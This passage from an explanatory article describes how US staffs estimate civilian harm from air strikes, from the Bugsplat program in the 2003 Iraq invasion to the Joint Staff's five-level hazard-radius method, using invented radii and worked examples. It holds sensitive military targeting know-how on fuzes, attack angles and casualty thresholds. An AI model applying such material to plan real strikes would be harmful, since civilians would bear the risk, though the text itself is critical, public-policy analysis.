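# Collateral damage estimation software from Bugsplat to automated tools

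## What a collateral damage estimate is and who uses it

A collateral damage estimate is a prediction of the harm that a military strike may do to civilians and civilian property. A commander's staff prepares it, and the commander weighs it with intelligence and legal advice when deciding whether to attack. In the US armed forces, these estimates cover most bombs, missiles and artillery shells, but not direct fire from tank cannon or most aircraft guns. American staffs have made them partly with software since late 2002. They first used a program nicknamed Bugsplat, then tools that carry out an official method step by step, and now AI systems that supply or speed up parts of the work.

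When a headquarters stands on a street of houses, the bomb that wrecks it will also send blast, metal fragments and broken masonry outward. Someone has to predict which houses these will reach, how many people will be inside at that hour, and how many of them the bomb will kill or injure. In an example from a presentation on targeting (Van Hoofstat, 2017), the target is a headquarters, the weapon is a Mk-82 (a 500-pound bomb), and the estimate is "D:250, N:12", which apparently means 250 casualties by day and 12 by night. A note restricts the attack to night time, so the estimate changed the timing of the attack but not the target or the bomb.

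The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction to all US commands, defines an estimate as "an approximate calculation of potential collateral damage", which analysts make before the attack. Collateral damage is unintentional or incidental harm to people or objects that would not be lawful targets in the circumstances at the time. Someone therefore has to decide who and what is civilian before analysts can estimate the harm. A school loses its protection if fighters store weapons there. Civilians inside a power station that also supplies an army count as possible casualties. So do people whom the enemy has forced or tricked into standing near a target, but the 2015 instruction excluded voluntary human shields on the presumption that they had joined the fighting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the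 US doctrine on targeting, does not make that presumption and treats human shields as civilians unless they take a direct part in hostilities. A crowd around a building can therefore add a great deal to an estimate or nothing, depending on a legal judgement about why the people are there.

### Identification, weaponeering and assessment

A collateral damage estimate assumes that the staff has identified the target correctly. The Joint Staff's briefing *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009) defines positive identification as reasonable certainty that the object of attack is a legitimate military target. The CDE analyst, who is trained and certified to produce estimates, checks only that someone else has made this identification, and stops work if no one has. This division matters because, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff noted in 2015, most collateral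 damage incidents result from misidentification. If the staff mistakes a family for a group of fighters, the estimate will not count them as civilians, however well the blast is modelled.

Human Rights Watch's *Off Target* (2003) describes an American air strike in Basra on 5 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, that was meant to kill Ali Hassan al-Majid, the general known as Chemical Ali. A bomb, probably a 500-pound laser-guided one, hit the intended house and destroyed the family homes on either side, killing seventeen civilians. Al-Majid survived, and the neighbours said they had never seen him in the area. A collateral damage estimate could have predicted the destruction next door, and Human Rights Watch inferred that the estimate for this strike did allow for heavy civilian harm, but it could not have shown whether al-Majid was in the house.

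Weaponeering is choosing the weapon, fuze, aimpoint and delivery that will have the desired effect on the target. The weaponeer starts from the target's size, shape and hardness, the damage the commander wants, and how the weapon will arrive, such as its angle of fall, and calculates how many weapons are needed. The CDE analyst then works out what else the plan will hit. In practice, the plan passes back and forth between them. A fuze that lets a bomb bury itself before it explodes keeps most of the fragments away from people and buildings nearby, but it may also spare the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore tell analysts to work with weaponeers to ensure that measures to protect civilians do not defeat the mission.

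Damage assessment comes after the strike and covers what actually happened. An estimate of twelve casualties doesn't show that the bomb hurt twelve people, and the assessment may not establish the true number either. Two days after the Basra strike, an American bomber hit a house in Baghdad where intelligence indicated Saddam Hussein was, and killed an estimated eighteen civilians. Major General Stanley McChrystal, then a senior operations officer on the Joint Staff, said the damage assessment at that point was "essentially a hole in the ground", according to Human Rights Watch.

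### What the law asks and what a number can answer

Estimates matter legally because the proportionality rule in the law of war forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Attackers also have a separate duty to take feasible precautions, meaning those practicable given the humanitarian and military circumstances and the information reasonably available at the time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in 2018 that attackers must make sure the target is military, take steps to limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be lawful. They must also warn civilians before a bombardment, unless the attack depends on surprise. Precautions are required even when a strike would pass the proportionality test. If the military advantage in Van Hoofstat's example could have justified 250 casualties,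 a commander who could just as well wait for nightfall would still have had to wait.

A collateral damage estimate gives the expected civilian harm for the proportionality comparison, but it does not measure military advantage. In the example, the advantage is described only in words, as making it harder for a hostile force to attack civilians in Tripoli by hitting the headquarters. There is no common scale for weighing that advantage against twelve casualties. A more accurate blast model would improve the casualty estimate but would not make the comparison any easier.

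The Joint Chiefs of Staff reduce the whole method to five questions:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected buildings or environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method of attack spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack cause?
5. Are the effects excessive in relation to the expected advantage, and must the decision go to a higher commander?

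Weapon data and software help with range, alternatives and casualties. The final item on the checklist covers both whether a strike needs higher approval and whether the harm is excessive. A staff can settle the first question almost mechanically, and for years American staffs did so by comparing the casualty estimate with a preset number, the casualty cutoff. There is no such test for whether harm is excessive. Because the two questions share a line, a busy staff might mistake the answer to one for the answer to the other.

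Official doctrine warns against letting the estimate decide whether to strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ruled out in 2018 any decision to strike made "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process", and their 2015 instruction cautions commanders not to mistake the figures for ground truth. France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), likewise calls the estimation method a "decision-support tool". The American instruction also tells commanders not to use the method as the sole reason for delaying an attack on a lawful target, and it lists military objectives and the risk to friendly forces among the factors that may outweigh the estimate. A commander who treats the number as advice can therefore refuse a strike with a low estimate, or approve one with a high estimate if the rules of the operation allow it.

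Even for civilian harm, the estimate is incomplete. Analysts assume that the weapon will work and arrive as planned. They leave out passers-by whose presence they cannot reasonably predict, and secondary explosions, such as those of ammunition stored at the target. A commander who knows there are rockets in the basement has to expect more harm than the estimate shows.

### The people in a strike decision

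A decision to strike usually involves five roles, each of which may occupy several people on a large staff. An intelligence analyst locates the target, works out what it is used for and identifies the buildings around it, usually from imagery no more than 90 days old. The weaponeer proposes a way of attacking it. The CDE analyst estimates what the proposed attack would do to the surroundings and looks for changes that would reduce the harm. A military lawyer, called a judge advocate in the US, advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that govern when forces may fire. The strike approval authority, a commander or official with the power to authorise the attack, then decides.

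The 2009 Joint Staff briefing has a diagram of this sequence for US Central Command, which ran the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. A strike request goes to targeting cells at several headquarters, which work on the estimate together, with help from intelligence agencies when needed. Staff then brief the commander, who approves or refuses the strike, and relay the decision to everyone involved.

Of the five, only the CDE analyst has a qualification centred on the estimate itself. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) describes a five-day course that ends with a practical and a written examination, each with a pass mark of 80 percent. Anyone who fails either has to repeat the whole course. The lesson on automated estimation comes after the examinations and does not count towards qualification, so students have to show that they can work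 the method with a worksheet or a calculator. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) came out, only the Joint Targeting School was accredited to teach the method. The 2026 syllabus lists eleven schools, including one run by NATO and others in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands.

The analyst's method and data come from two institutions. The Joint Staff, which serves the Joint Chiefs, writes the policy and the standard method and oversees the development of automated tools. The Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME), a Pentagon body, produces the weapon-effects data and validates the tools that calculate or display it.

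### Deliberate and dynamic strikes

The time available for an estimate depends on whether the strike is deliberate or dynamic. Staffs plan deliberate strikes in advance, while dynamic strikes hit targets that appear during operations and leave little time. The terms date from the 2007 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60*; before that, American doctrine used the terms "planned" and "immediate" targeting. The distinction concerns time, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* calls it a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones. Planners can often schedule an attack on a vehicle, and a building can become an urgent target overnight if someone the military is targeting enters it.

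A senior Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that staffs had completed collateral damage estimates for all the preplanned targets many months before the 2003 war began. For targets that emerged during the war, they still made an estimate, but "very quickly", with software to model the effects. McChrystal said that such strikes still went through legal review, but at a much faster pace.

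The quickest estimate, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff call a field estimate, needs no staff. An air controller on the ground, a forward observer or the aircrew judges the likely harm and usually reports it by voice, so a couple of people on a radio may fill the roles of weaponeer, analyst and observer. The 2015 instruction describes this as a degraded mode that can increase risk, and it asks commanders to keep a certified analyst somewhere in the approval chain.

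The practical case for software is speed, but speed can also change how much people deliberate over a strike. When a team spends an afternoon on an estimate, its members have a chance to argue about the target, the fuze and the hour of attack. Software that produces an estimate in seconds may give them more time for that argument, or it may lead them to skip it. An assessment of any generation of the software should therefore cover who deliberated over the strike and how much the commander relied on the estimate.

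## Bugsplat and FAST-CD in the 2003 invasion of Iraq

Bugsplat was a computer program that predicted the shape of the area a bomb would damage. It was named after its output, an irregular blob that looked like an insect on a windscreen. The Joint Warfare Analysis Center, a military analysis office at Dahlgren, Virginia, developed it, and the invasion of Iraq in March 2003 was the first major war for which the US armed forces had it. The Seattle Times' *'Bugsplat' computer program aims to limit civilian deaths at targets* is the main public account of how it worked. The article appeared a month before the invasion and relied mostly on Air Force officials.

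### Circles and early computer models

Before Bugsplat, planners usually drew a circle around the target to show how far a bomb's effects would reach, and looked for civilians inside it. The method needs only a map, an aimpoint and a radius for each weapon. It assumes that danger depends on distance alone, so two houses 150 metres from the aimpoint count as equally exposed even if one stands behind a hill and the other on open ground. It also doesn't account for the aircraft's direction of approach.

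A short notice on Military.com, *"Bugsplat" Predicts Bombs' Impact*, gave the circle as one reason why "precision" weapons killed so many civilians. Whether that is right depends on how planners chose the radius, because a circle based on the bomb's average reach leaves out some houses that the bomb could hit. A radius equal to the bomb's longest reach is more cautious, since the circle then includes every house at risk and some that are safe.

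Military researchers had been working for decades on better ways to estimate damage than a circle, at first for nuclear weapons. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Collateral Damage Probability Models* (1980), a study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, examined what a tactical nuclear strike would do to homes in small West European towns. The contractor checked masonry buildings in the American damage surveys of Hiroshima and Nagasaki for signs that one building had shielded another from the blast, or that the direction a building faced had affected the damage. It also wrote a prototype algorithm for predicting damage to a whole town, and kept it small enough to run on a programmable pocket calculator.

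The calculation relied on a curve, p(d), that gave the probability of damage to a house at distance d from the explosion. The expected number of damaged houses is the sum of p(d) over all the houses in the town. Ten houses that each have a 0.3 probability of damage together add three to the total. The calculator algorithm approximated this sum without going through the buildings one by one, and Science Applications, Inc. compared its results with a full count. With such a curve, the probability of damage declines gradually instead of dropping sharply at the edge of a circle, but it still depends only on distance. The contractor separately studied shielding and orientation, which gave reasons to think that the probability should depend on more than distance.

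Pressure to predict civilian harm from conventional bombs grew after 13 February 1991, when an American air strike on the al-Firdos bunker in Baghdad killed about 288 people sheltering there. According to Salon's *When is an accidental civilian death not an accident?* (2007), General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the war, then reviewed every proposed target himself. About 90 percent of the bombs in that war were unguided, and predicting a bomb's effects in detail is not much use if it may land somewhere else. Human Rights Watch put the guided share at roughly a third in Yugoslavia in 1999 and nearly two-thirds in Iraq in 2003, when American and British aircraft dropped 29,199 bombs. As more bombs hit their aimpoints, modeling the effects of each one there became more useful.

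The evidence that Bugsplat was used in Kosovo is thin and contradictory. In *Forensic architecture*, the architect Eyal Weizman dates its use to the 1999 air campaign over Serbia, in which more than 500 civilians died during 78 days of bombing. He interviewed Marc Garlasco, a Pentagon intelligence analyst who worked on targets in both wars. But The Seattle Times reported in February 2003 that the program had been approved only two months earlier. It quoted Sarah Sewall, who was directing a Harvard study of civilian suffering in war, as saying that no one had yet used it for targeting. The newspaper's date is the better evidence for the finished program because it was reported at the time and came from the service that was about to use it. Analysts may well have had an earlier version, or another model from Dahlgren, in 1999.

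### The damage footprint

A bomb's damage footprint is the irregular area in which it is likely to do harm when dropped in a given way. Officials told the newspaper that Bugsplat calculated this footprint from the bomb's type and size, the aircraft and its altitude, and the terrain or object the bomb would strike. They did not publish the equations, but the physics of an exploding bomb explains why each of these factors matters.

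A bomb is roughly a cylinder, and most fragments of its steel case fly out at right angles to its long axis. If it falls nose down, the fragments spread in every direction and the footprint is nearly circular. If it comes in at a shallow angle, they fly mainly to the left and right of its path. The aircraft's speed, altitude and manoeuvre help determine that angle. A larger bomb carries more explosive to drive the blast and the fragments. Rising ground or a solid wall stops some of the fragments, and a building absorbs part of the energy of a bomb that explodes deep inside it.

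Suppose a bomb arrives at a shallow angle and its footprint is an ellipse that extends 240 metres to either side of the flight path but only 80 metres ahead of and behind the target. (The figures are invented, and real footprints are less regular.) House A is 150 metres straight ahead of the target, and House B is 200 metres to one side. A planner who uses circles might choose a radius of 160 metres, halfway between the ellipse's long and short reach, or a more cautious 240 metres.

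| Method | House A (150 m ahead) | House B (200 m to the side) |
|---|---|---|
| Circle of 160 m | Inside | Outside |
| Circle of 240 m | Inside | Inside |
| Footprint | Outside | Inside |
| Footprint, approach turned by 90 degrees | Inside | Outside |

The smaller circle includes house A, which is safe, and leaves out house B, which is not. The larger circle includes every house at risk, but it also includes house A and covers three times the area of the footprint. In a town, that could lead planners to flag a great many houses that are not at risk.

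Turning the approach by 90 degrees puts house A in danger and spares house B. If only one house is occupied, the planner can protect the family inside by asking the pilot to approach from another direction. A circle cannot show this because it is the same from every direction.

US Central Command used a similar case in its briefing *Targeting and Collateral Damage* (2003), given two weeks before the war. The slides show a military headquarters with civilian housing inside the "maximum weapon effects area". The potential for collateral damage is rated high. Planners have five ways to reduce it: a smaller weapon, a different fuze, another aimpoint, limits on the angle and direction of attack, and a time when few people are there. On the next slide, the area is smaller, the housing lies outside it and the rating is low.

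Four of these measures shrink, move or turn the footprint, while timing changes only how many people are inside it. The footprint is therefore at most half of a casualty prediction, which also requires a count of the people in the buildings. The briefing also told the public, on the eve of war, that the desired effect on the target is achieved "in every case". This omits the cases in which a smaller bomb or a deeper fuze would have left the headquarters standing.

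### One program with two names

By February 2003 the program had a more formal name, FAST-CD (Fast Assessment Strike Tool – Collateral Damage), but officials continued to call it Bugsplat. Weizman writes that the military changed the name because comparing dead civilians to squashed insects was politically unhelpful. The program later gained official authorization under the name FAST-CD.

In March 2003 *Bugsplat*, a satirical column in The Village Voice, confused the program in the news with a feature of a different piece of software. It quoted an Air Force web page about the Combat Weapon Delivery Software, which the service used to plan bombing runs by fighters and bombers. The page listed a "Bugsplat plot capability for collateral damage estimation" among the software's improvements, and the columnist wrote that Bugsplat came with the Air Force's package.

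The weapon delivery software and Dahlgren's program were probably related but separate. The delivery software, which came on a CD-ROM, worked out how an aircraft should release its weapons in level flight, in a dive or in a climbing toss. Because it already calculated the bomb's path, it had most of what it needed to draw a footprint, so adding a plot made sense. Dahlgren's program assessed collateral damage, and officials described it as a tool in its own right. Most likely, "bugsplat" was the word for this kind of picture, which both programs could draw, and it became the Dahlgren program's nickname. No one has documented whether the two shared any code. If planners used the word before the program was approved, that might also explain why Weizman's account places Bugsplat in 1999.

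### Minutes instead of hours

A planner could run Bugsplat in five to ten minutes. If the result left doubts, the planner could send the proposed attack to Dahlgren, where engineers had more sophisticated tools, but a review there took at least four hours. In that time, a planner using Bugsplat could test at least 24 versions of the attack, changing the fuze in one and the heading in the next. This speed was probably a larger change than any gain in accuracy. The five measures in Central Command's briefing are useful only if planners have time to test the effect of each.

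The program also moved work from engineers in Virginia to planners near the war. The engineers put their knowledge into it in advance, then saw only the cases that the planners could not settle or chose to refer. *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz 2003) describes one such group of planners at an air base in the Gulf region. The Time Sensitive Targeting Team worked around the clock to estimate the harm from urgent strikes, while aircraft flew between 1,500 and almost 2,000 sorties a day. It used "several types" of computer model, which the article does not name. Master Sergeant Douglas Frickey, the team's senior enlisted member, said that estimation was a discipline and not a true science, and that on-the-job training was the only schooling available.

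That last remark is more believable because it comes from a military press office article meant to reassure. An engineer at Dahlgren would know where a model was weak, but a sergeant who had learned it at work might know only that it usually gave an answer. Reports of high expected damage went automatically up the chain of command, as far as the secretary of defense if necessary. But if the model underestimated the damage so much that no one saw it as high, the report stayed with the team.

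The Seattle Times reported that some defence experts who knew the program expected it to be of limited help against missile launchers and vehicles that appeared suddenly and had to be struck at once. Their doubt was reasonable, because to draw a useful footprint, planners need to know where the bomb will land and what stands around that spot. They can prepare this months ahead for a headquarters, but a launcher may be in a different street by the time the program has finished. Sewall had a broader reservation, saying that using the program would be "learn as you go" because no one had tried it in war.

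### Room for bigger bombs

The officials who praised Bugsplat's precision also told the newspaper that it could embolden commanders to order bigger bombs than they would have with a cruder model. Brigadier General Kelvin Coppock, director of intelligence for Air Combat Command, said Bugsplat would let the Air Force attack the sites it wanted to attack "with confidence that we're not going to cause collateral damage".

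This could happen with house A. Suppose it is the only house nearby and the footprint in the example is for a 500-pound bomb. Under the cautious circle of 240 metres, even that bomb endangers the house, so the planner has to find a smaller weapon or give up the attack. The house is 70 metres outside the footprint, however, so a planner using the footprint may consider a 2,000-pound bomb, which holds nearly five times as much explosive. Blast distances grow roughly with the cube root of the explosive, so the blast reaches about 1.7 times as far. If the whole footprint grows in that proportion, it extends 136 metres ahead of the target, and house A, at 150 metres, is still outside.

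According to the model, the family is safe in both attacks, but the margin has fallen from 70 metres to 14. An error of little more than a tenth in the predicted reach would put the house inside the footprint. Because the circle was a conservative estimate that overstated the danger, it also protected the family against unforeseen errors, such as a wrong angle of fall. A better model removes that protection unless planners add a margin of their own.

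A bigger bomb isn't always worse for civilians, because destroying the target the first time may prevent the need for a second attack on the same street. The officials gave no example of a strike in which Bugsplat had led to a larger weapon, so it is unclear how often this happened in Iraq. Their remark is still important because they supported the program. They expected commanders to use some of the gain in precision to destroy more targets, and only the rest to spare civilians.

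### Planned targets

Staffs had estimated the damage from the preplanned targets many months before the war, but Bugsplat gained approval only about three months before the invasion. Many of the first estimates must therefore have come from older methods, or from the program before its approval. Bugsplat most likely contributed to the work on the planned targets in the winter of 2002–03, when planners reviewed those that had looked worst.

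Garlasco wrote in Salon that in January 2003 the target list included about 300 targets with high expected collateral damage, meaning more than thirty civilian deaths. Strikes at that level needed approval from Washington. Planners then had the Air Force "play with the bomb angles, fusing, bomb tonnage", and the number fell to about 25. A Central Command official independently gave Human Rights Watch a figure of 24 to 28 such targets, and said that American forces eventually hit twenty of them. The president received a briefing on each, including the number of civilians who would probably die even in the best circumstances. Garlasco recalled that all of them were approved except the Al-Rasheed hotel and the Ministry of Information, where foreign journalists were staying.

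The impressive fall from 300 targets to 25 was based on predicted deaths. The new angles and fuzes saved a great many people if the models were right, but if the models were wrong, part of the predicted improvement did not happen. A target also left the list as soon as its estimate dropped below the threshold, so reducing a strike's expected deaths from 40 to 28 counted as much as reducing them to zero.

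After a month of investigation in Iraq, Human Rights Watch concluded that the estimation process had worked well for preplanned targets and that most of the bombing had done little harm to civilians. The software was only partly responsible, because some of the planners' other choices would have protected people even if they had still been drawing circles to estimate damage. Planners avoided power plants, bridges and public water facilities, bombed largely at night, and used delayed fuzes to keep the blast within the building. Human Rights Watch also noted that most of the government and military sites attacked were in places closed to the public.

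Salon, by contrast, described the 2003 estimates as crude because the computer models used outdated figures for population density. This criticism is compatible with the officials' claim that Bugsplat was a significant advance. Bugsplat improved predictions of which buildings a bomb would damage, but planners still depended on old statistics to estimate how many people were inside. By 2007, Salon reported, planners could sometimes count the women and children near a target on live drone video.

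### The leadership strikes

The worst results came from dynamic strikes on Iraqi leaders. Human Rights Watch counted fifty such strikes, none of which killed its target. It investigated four of them, including the attacks in Basra and on the house in Baghdad's Mansur district, and found that they had killed 42 civilians.

| Place | Intended target | Weapons | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dura farm, Baghdad | Saddam Hussein | Four 2,000-pound bombs, up to 40 cruise missiles | 1 |
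| Tuwaisi, Basra | Ali Hassan al-Majid | Probably two 500-pound bombs, one of which missed | 17 |
| Karrada, Baghdad | Watban, Saddam's half-brother | Two bombs | 6 |
| Mansur, Baghdad | Saddam Hussein | Four 2,000-pound bombs | About 18 |

The attack on the Dura farm, on the edge of Baghdad, was by far the heaviest. It killed the fewest people but wounded fourteen. The bomb that hit the house in Basra was the smallest guided bomb then available. Ten of the dead there were members of the Hamudi family next door, who had gathered in a reinforced concrete room because they thought it was the safest place. A good footprint would have included their home, but a planner would have needed information about the family to know that thirteen people were in it that night.

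The other Basra bomb landed on a road a few hundred metres away. Estimates assume that a weapon arrives as planned, so an estimate for the intended house would not have covered that road.

A Defense Department source told Human Rights Watch that Central Command did not make adequate estimates for every leadership strike because it believed there was no time. In the Mansur strike, 45 minutes passed between the first report that Saddam might be in the building and the explosion. The bomber's flight took about 12 of those minutes, which left about 33 to interpret the intelligence, plan the attack and get a decision. A Defense Department official said the estimate for this strike was inadequate because there was too little time.

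Yet Bugsplat would have needed at most ten of those 33 minutes, so its speed was evidently not the obstacle. Someone still had to establish which building to hit, what the neighbouring ones were made of and how many people lived in them, and the software did not speed up that work. It may even have made matters worse, if a quick result made hurried staff feel that the estimate was complete. There is no direct evidence of this in the Mansur case, because the sources do not say whether anyone ran the program.

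The intelligence was a more basic problem. American forces located some of the leaders by their Thuraya satellite phones, which gave a position accurate only to within 100 metres, so the caller could be anywhere in an area of about 31,400 square metres. The type of bomb dropped on Mansur usually lands within about 13 metres of its aimpoint. Planners could predict the damage to houses around an aimpoint quite precisely, but had only a rough idea of whether it was the right aimpoint. Informants were supposed to narrow the search, but in the Dura and Mansur attacks they were wrong too.

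Human Rights Watch blamed the haste for civilian deaths, arguing that it prevented proper estimates. That is plausible for Mansur, where a fuller review might have led planners to ask for something smaller than four 2,000-pound bombs. It is less plausible for Basra, where the estimate apparently did allow for heavy civilian harm and commanders may have accepted that harm because al-Majid was such a valuable target.

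### Marc Garlasco's account

Most accounts of the war mention only "a computer model" or "software". Garlasco is the only person known to have described using Bugsplat by name. He was the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting, and in the months before the invasion he planned attacks on Saddam Hussein and other leaders. For each attack, he had to estimate how many civilians it would kill.

He told Weizman in 2009 that everything depended on "energy transfer", meaning how the force of the explosion passes into a structure. The inputs he listed went well beyond those in the newspaper's report and included the building's size and materials, the amount of steel in its frame and glass in its front, and the type of soil. He considered these together with the bomb, its fuze, the direction of attack, and the number of people in and around the building, which changed with the time of day. For this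 work he had to teach himself some architecture and structural engineering.

In this description the program produces a number of deaths, whereas in the officials' description of February 2003 it produces a picture of damage. Perhaps it did both, or perhaps analysts such as Garlasco took the picture from the program and worked out the deaths from population figures, and the two steps merged in his memory or in Weizman's retelling. The difference affects how much judgment was left to the analyst. Someone given only a picture would still have to consider who lived in each house, and could less easily move on to the next target than someone given a number of deaths.

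Drawing on the interview, Weizman argues that without a limit on civilian deaths, the military would have used a bomb large enough to flatten the building and everything near it. The limit, and a program to test plans against it, he says, allowed planners to aim to destroy only the top floors of a tower or one wing of a large building. He calls this the design of ruins. This describes well what the footprint made possible, but he underrates the other reasons to use small bombs, such as keeping a city usable for the army about to occupy it.

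Garlasco also told him that he had been involved in the killing of about 250 civilians in Iraq. Weizman treats this as the toll of all fifty leadership strikes and writes that Human Rights Watch later verified it. The organization's published chapter on the air war documents fewer such deaths: the 42 in four strikes, and another 49 in attacks around al-Shatra and al-Rashidiyya that may have been aimed at leaders. The figure of 250 is therefore Garlasco's own. It would average five deaths per strike, far below the thirty that would have required a decision in Washington.

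Soon after the fall of Baghdad, Garlasco left the Pentagon for Human Rights Watch, which sent him on his first visit to Iraq to investigate the bombing. He helped write the report on strikes he had helped plan, including the one in Basra. He knew where to look for the ruins and had an inside knowledge of the air campaign that few investigators have had. But because he contributed to the Human Rights Watch report, it and his interviews are not independent sources. Where they agree about the leadership strikes, both may rely on him.

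## The standard method of hazard radii and casualty arithmetic

The standard method, formally the Joint Staff's collateral damage estimation methodology (CDM), puts the knowledge of how bombs do harm, which Bugsplat kept inside a program, into a written procedure and tables. An analyst can use these to make an estimate with recent imagery, a ruler and a calculator. Software speeds up the work, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in 2009 that analysts could follow the steps "with or without" an automated tool. They authorised two tools, including Bugsplat under its later name, FAST-CD.

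The method already existed in a manual, CJCSM 3160.01B of August 2007. In February 2009 the Joint Chiefs replaced the manual with an instruction, CJCSI 3160.01, which combined its contents with their policy on no-strike lists, the records of places in a country that forces should not attack. Stanley McChrystal, then director of the Joint Staff, signed the instruction. An A edition followed in October 2012, a B edition in December 2015, and another edition in 2021. The syllabus for the analysts' course (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2026) cites an E edition of 31 July 2024.

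The 2009 and 2015 texts set out the whole procedure, but some details have changed since. Defense Daily reported that the Pentagon says it routinely updates the method, and in 2018 the Pentagon removed from doctrine the casualty cutoff that the last step in both texts depends on.

### The hazard radius and the hazard area

The hazard radius, officially the collateral effects radius (CER), is the distance within which a weapon's risk to people or buildings exceeds a set threshold. Before 2009 it was called the "effective miss distance". The JTCG/ME calculates the radii from computer models, weapons tests and combat observations, and distributes them in tables on a classified network. Analysts can look up a radius without knowing the physics behind it.

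Each radius has two parts: the reach of the weapon's effects and an allowance for the weapon landing in the wrong place. The allowance, known as total error, itself combines two errors. Delivery error is how far from the aimpoint the weapon may land, and target location error is how far the target's recorded position may be from its true one. Both are 90 percent figures, so nine weapons in ten should land within the delivery error and one in ten will land outside it. The formula is:

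total error = √(delivery error² + target location error²)

Suppose the delivery error is 12 metres and the location error is 5 metres. All the distances in this example are invented, because the real tables are secret. The total error is then 13 metres rather than 17, because the two errors are unlikely to be large at the same time and in the same direction. If the bomb's fragments are dangerous out to 230 metres, the radius is about 243 metres, which the table might round up to 250.

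The tables for guided weapons assume that the staff has precise coordinates for the target. With only a satellite phone's position, as in some of the leadership strikes of 2003, the location error would be about 100 metres. The total error in the example would then be about 101 metres, and the radius would grow to about 331 metres. Planners could measure the coordinates of a particular house precisely and get the normal radius from the tables, but the calculation would then leave out any doubt about whether it was the right house.

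The analyst draws the collateral hazard area (CHA) by measuring the hazard radius outward on imagery. The area is a circle if measured from a single aimpoint, or a larger shape with rounded corners if measured from the boundary of a barracks or factory. For artillery or a string of unguided bombs, the analyst measures from the edge of the zone where the munitions are expected to land. The analyst then looks for anything civilian inside the area.

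In one respect, the standard method returned to the circles that Bugsplat had replaced. A radius is a single number that anyone can look up and check. Because it represents the largest distance at which the weapon is hazardous, it also restores some of the safety margin that a more exact footprint removes. But the circle takes in many buildings that are in little danger, and if analysts stopped there, almost any target in a town would look too dangerous to bomb. The rest of the method largely serves to reduce this very cautious first circle.

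### The five levels

The method answers its five questions through five levels of analysis. Level 1 covers the first two questions: the analyst identifies the target and checks which civilian people and objects are within range. At Levels 2, 3 and 4, the analyst looks for a way to attack that would spare them. At Level 5, the analyst estimates the number of casualties and determines whether the decision must go to a higher authority. At each of the first four levels, the result is "low" if nothing civilian is inside the hazard area and "high" if something is. After a high result, the analyst moves to the next level, where more restrictions on the attack make the hazard radius smaller.

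The table gives the thresholds from the 2009 text, with invented radii.

| Level | What the radius covers | Threshold | What a "low" result permits | Invented radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon | Under 10% probability of serious or lethal injury to a person standing in the open | Almost any conventional weapon | 600 m |
| 2 | The guided weapon with the largest radius | Same | Any guided weapon of that class | 350 m |
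| 3 | One warhead with one kind of fuze | Same | That warhead and fuze, or a warhead with a smaller radius | 250 m, or 120 m if buried |
| 4 | One buried warhead and one type of building | Under 1% structural damage | That warhead, with a delayed fuze and a set direction of attack | 44 m |
| 5 | The radius from level 3 or 4 | The casualty cutoff | The attack worked out at the earlier levels | – |

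Suppose that the target is a militia headquarters and that the nearest house stands 100 metres from the aimpoint.

At level 1, which the Joint Chiefs call the most important and complex step, the analyst first checks that someone has positively identified the target and that the rules of engagement allow an attack on it. The analyst then searches the imagery for everything civilian within 600 metres. In 2009 the imagery could be no more than 90 days old, or 180 if there was no sign that the area had changed. The house is well within that distance, so the result is high. If the headquarters also had a civilian function, the analyst would have to estimate casualties at level 5 regardless of the results at the other levels.

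Level 1 also covers places that could spread harm far beyond any hazard radius, such as refineries, fertiliser works and paper mills. For these, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon agency that deals with chemical, biological and nuclear threats, uses its own software to predict where a toxic cloud would drift. Under the 2009 rules, analysts had to request this prediction even when the planned attack would not damage the plant. They asked the agency to assume that the bomb had missed its target and hit the plant, although the method otherwise ignores the possibility of a miss. The commander received the prediction as a note, separate from the casualty estimate.

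At level 2, the analyst draws a circle of 350 metres around the aimpoint, and the house is still inside. Under the 2009 procedure for unguided bombs and artillery, the analyst instead compared the target's shortest side with a minimum target size, which depended on the error of the aircraft or gun. If most of a gun's shells would land in a square 150 metres wide, for example, a compound 80 metres across was too small a target, and the staff had to consider guided weapons seriously. Even a large enough target could not get a low result at this level, because the risk from unguided weapons always required closer analysis.

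At level 3, the analyst considers a particular warhead and fuze. If the bomb explodes on the surface, its hazard radius is 250 metres. If a delayed fuze lets it enter the ground before exploding, the main danger is soil and rock from the crater, and the radius falls to 120 metres, which still includes the house. If only a surface explosion could destroy the headquarters, the analyst would skip level 4 and estimate casualties.

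Level 4 switches to a threshold for damage to buildings. It assumes that civilians are indoors, where walls shelter them from fragments and the main danger is the building collapsing on them. The radius therefore depends on how well each type of building withstands blast. The Joint Chiefs' instruction defines the threshold in one place as less than 1 percent structural damage, and in another as less than a 1 percent probability of damage. Readers of the instruction alone can't tell which definition the tables follow. The invented radius for a brick house is 44 metres, so the house at 100 metres is outside it and the result is low.

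That result applies only if the pilot uses the bomb with a delayed fuze and, under the 2009 rules, approaches from a stated direction. Weapons overshoot their aimpoint more often than they fall short, and tests had shown that most of the lethal effects occur in the half-circle ahead of the bomb. The rules therefore kept some of the footprint's directionality by restricting the pilot's approach instead of changing the shape on the map.

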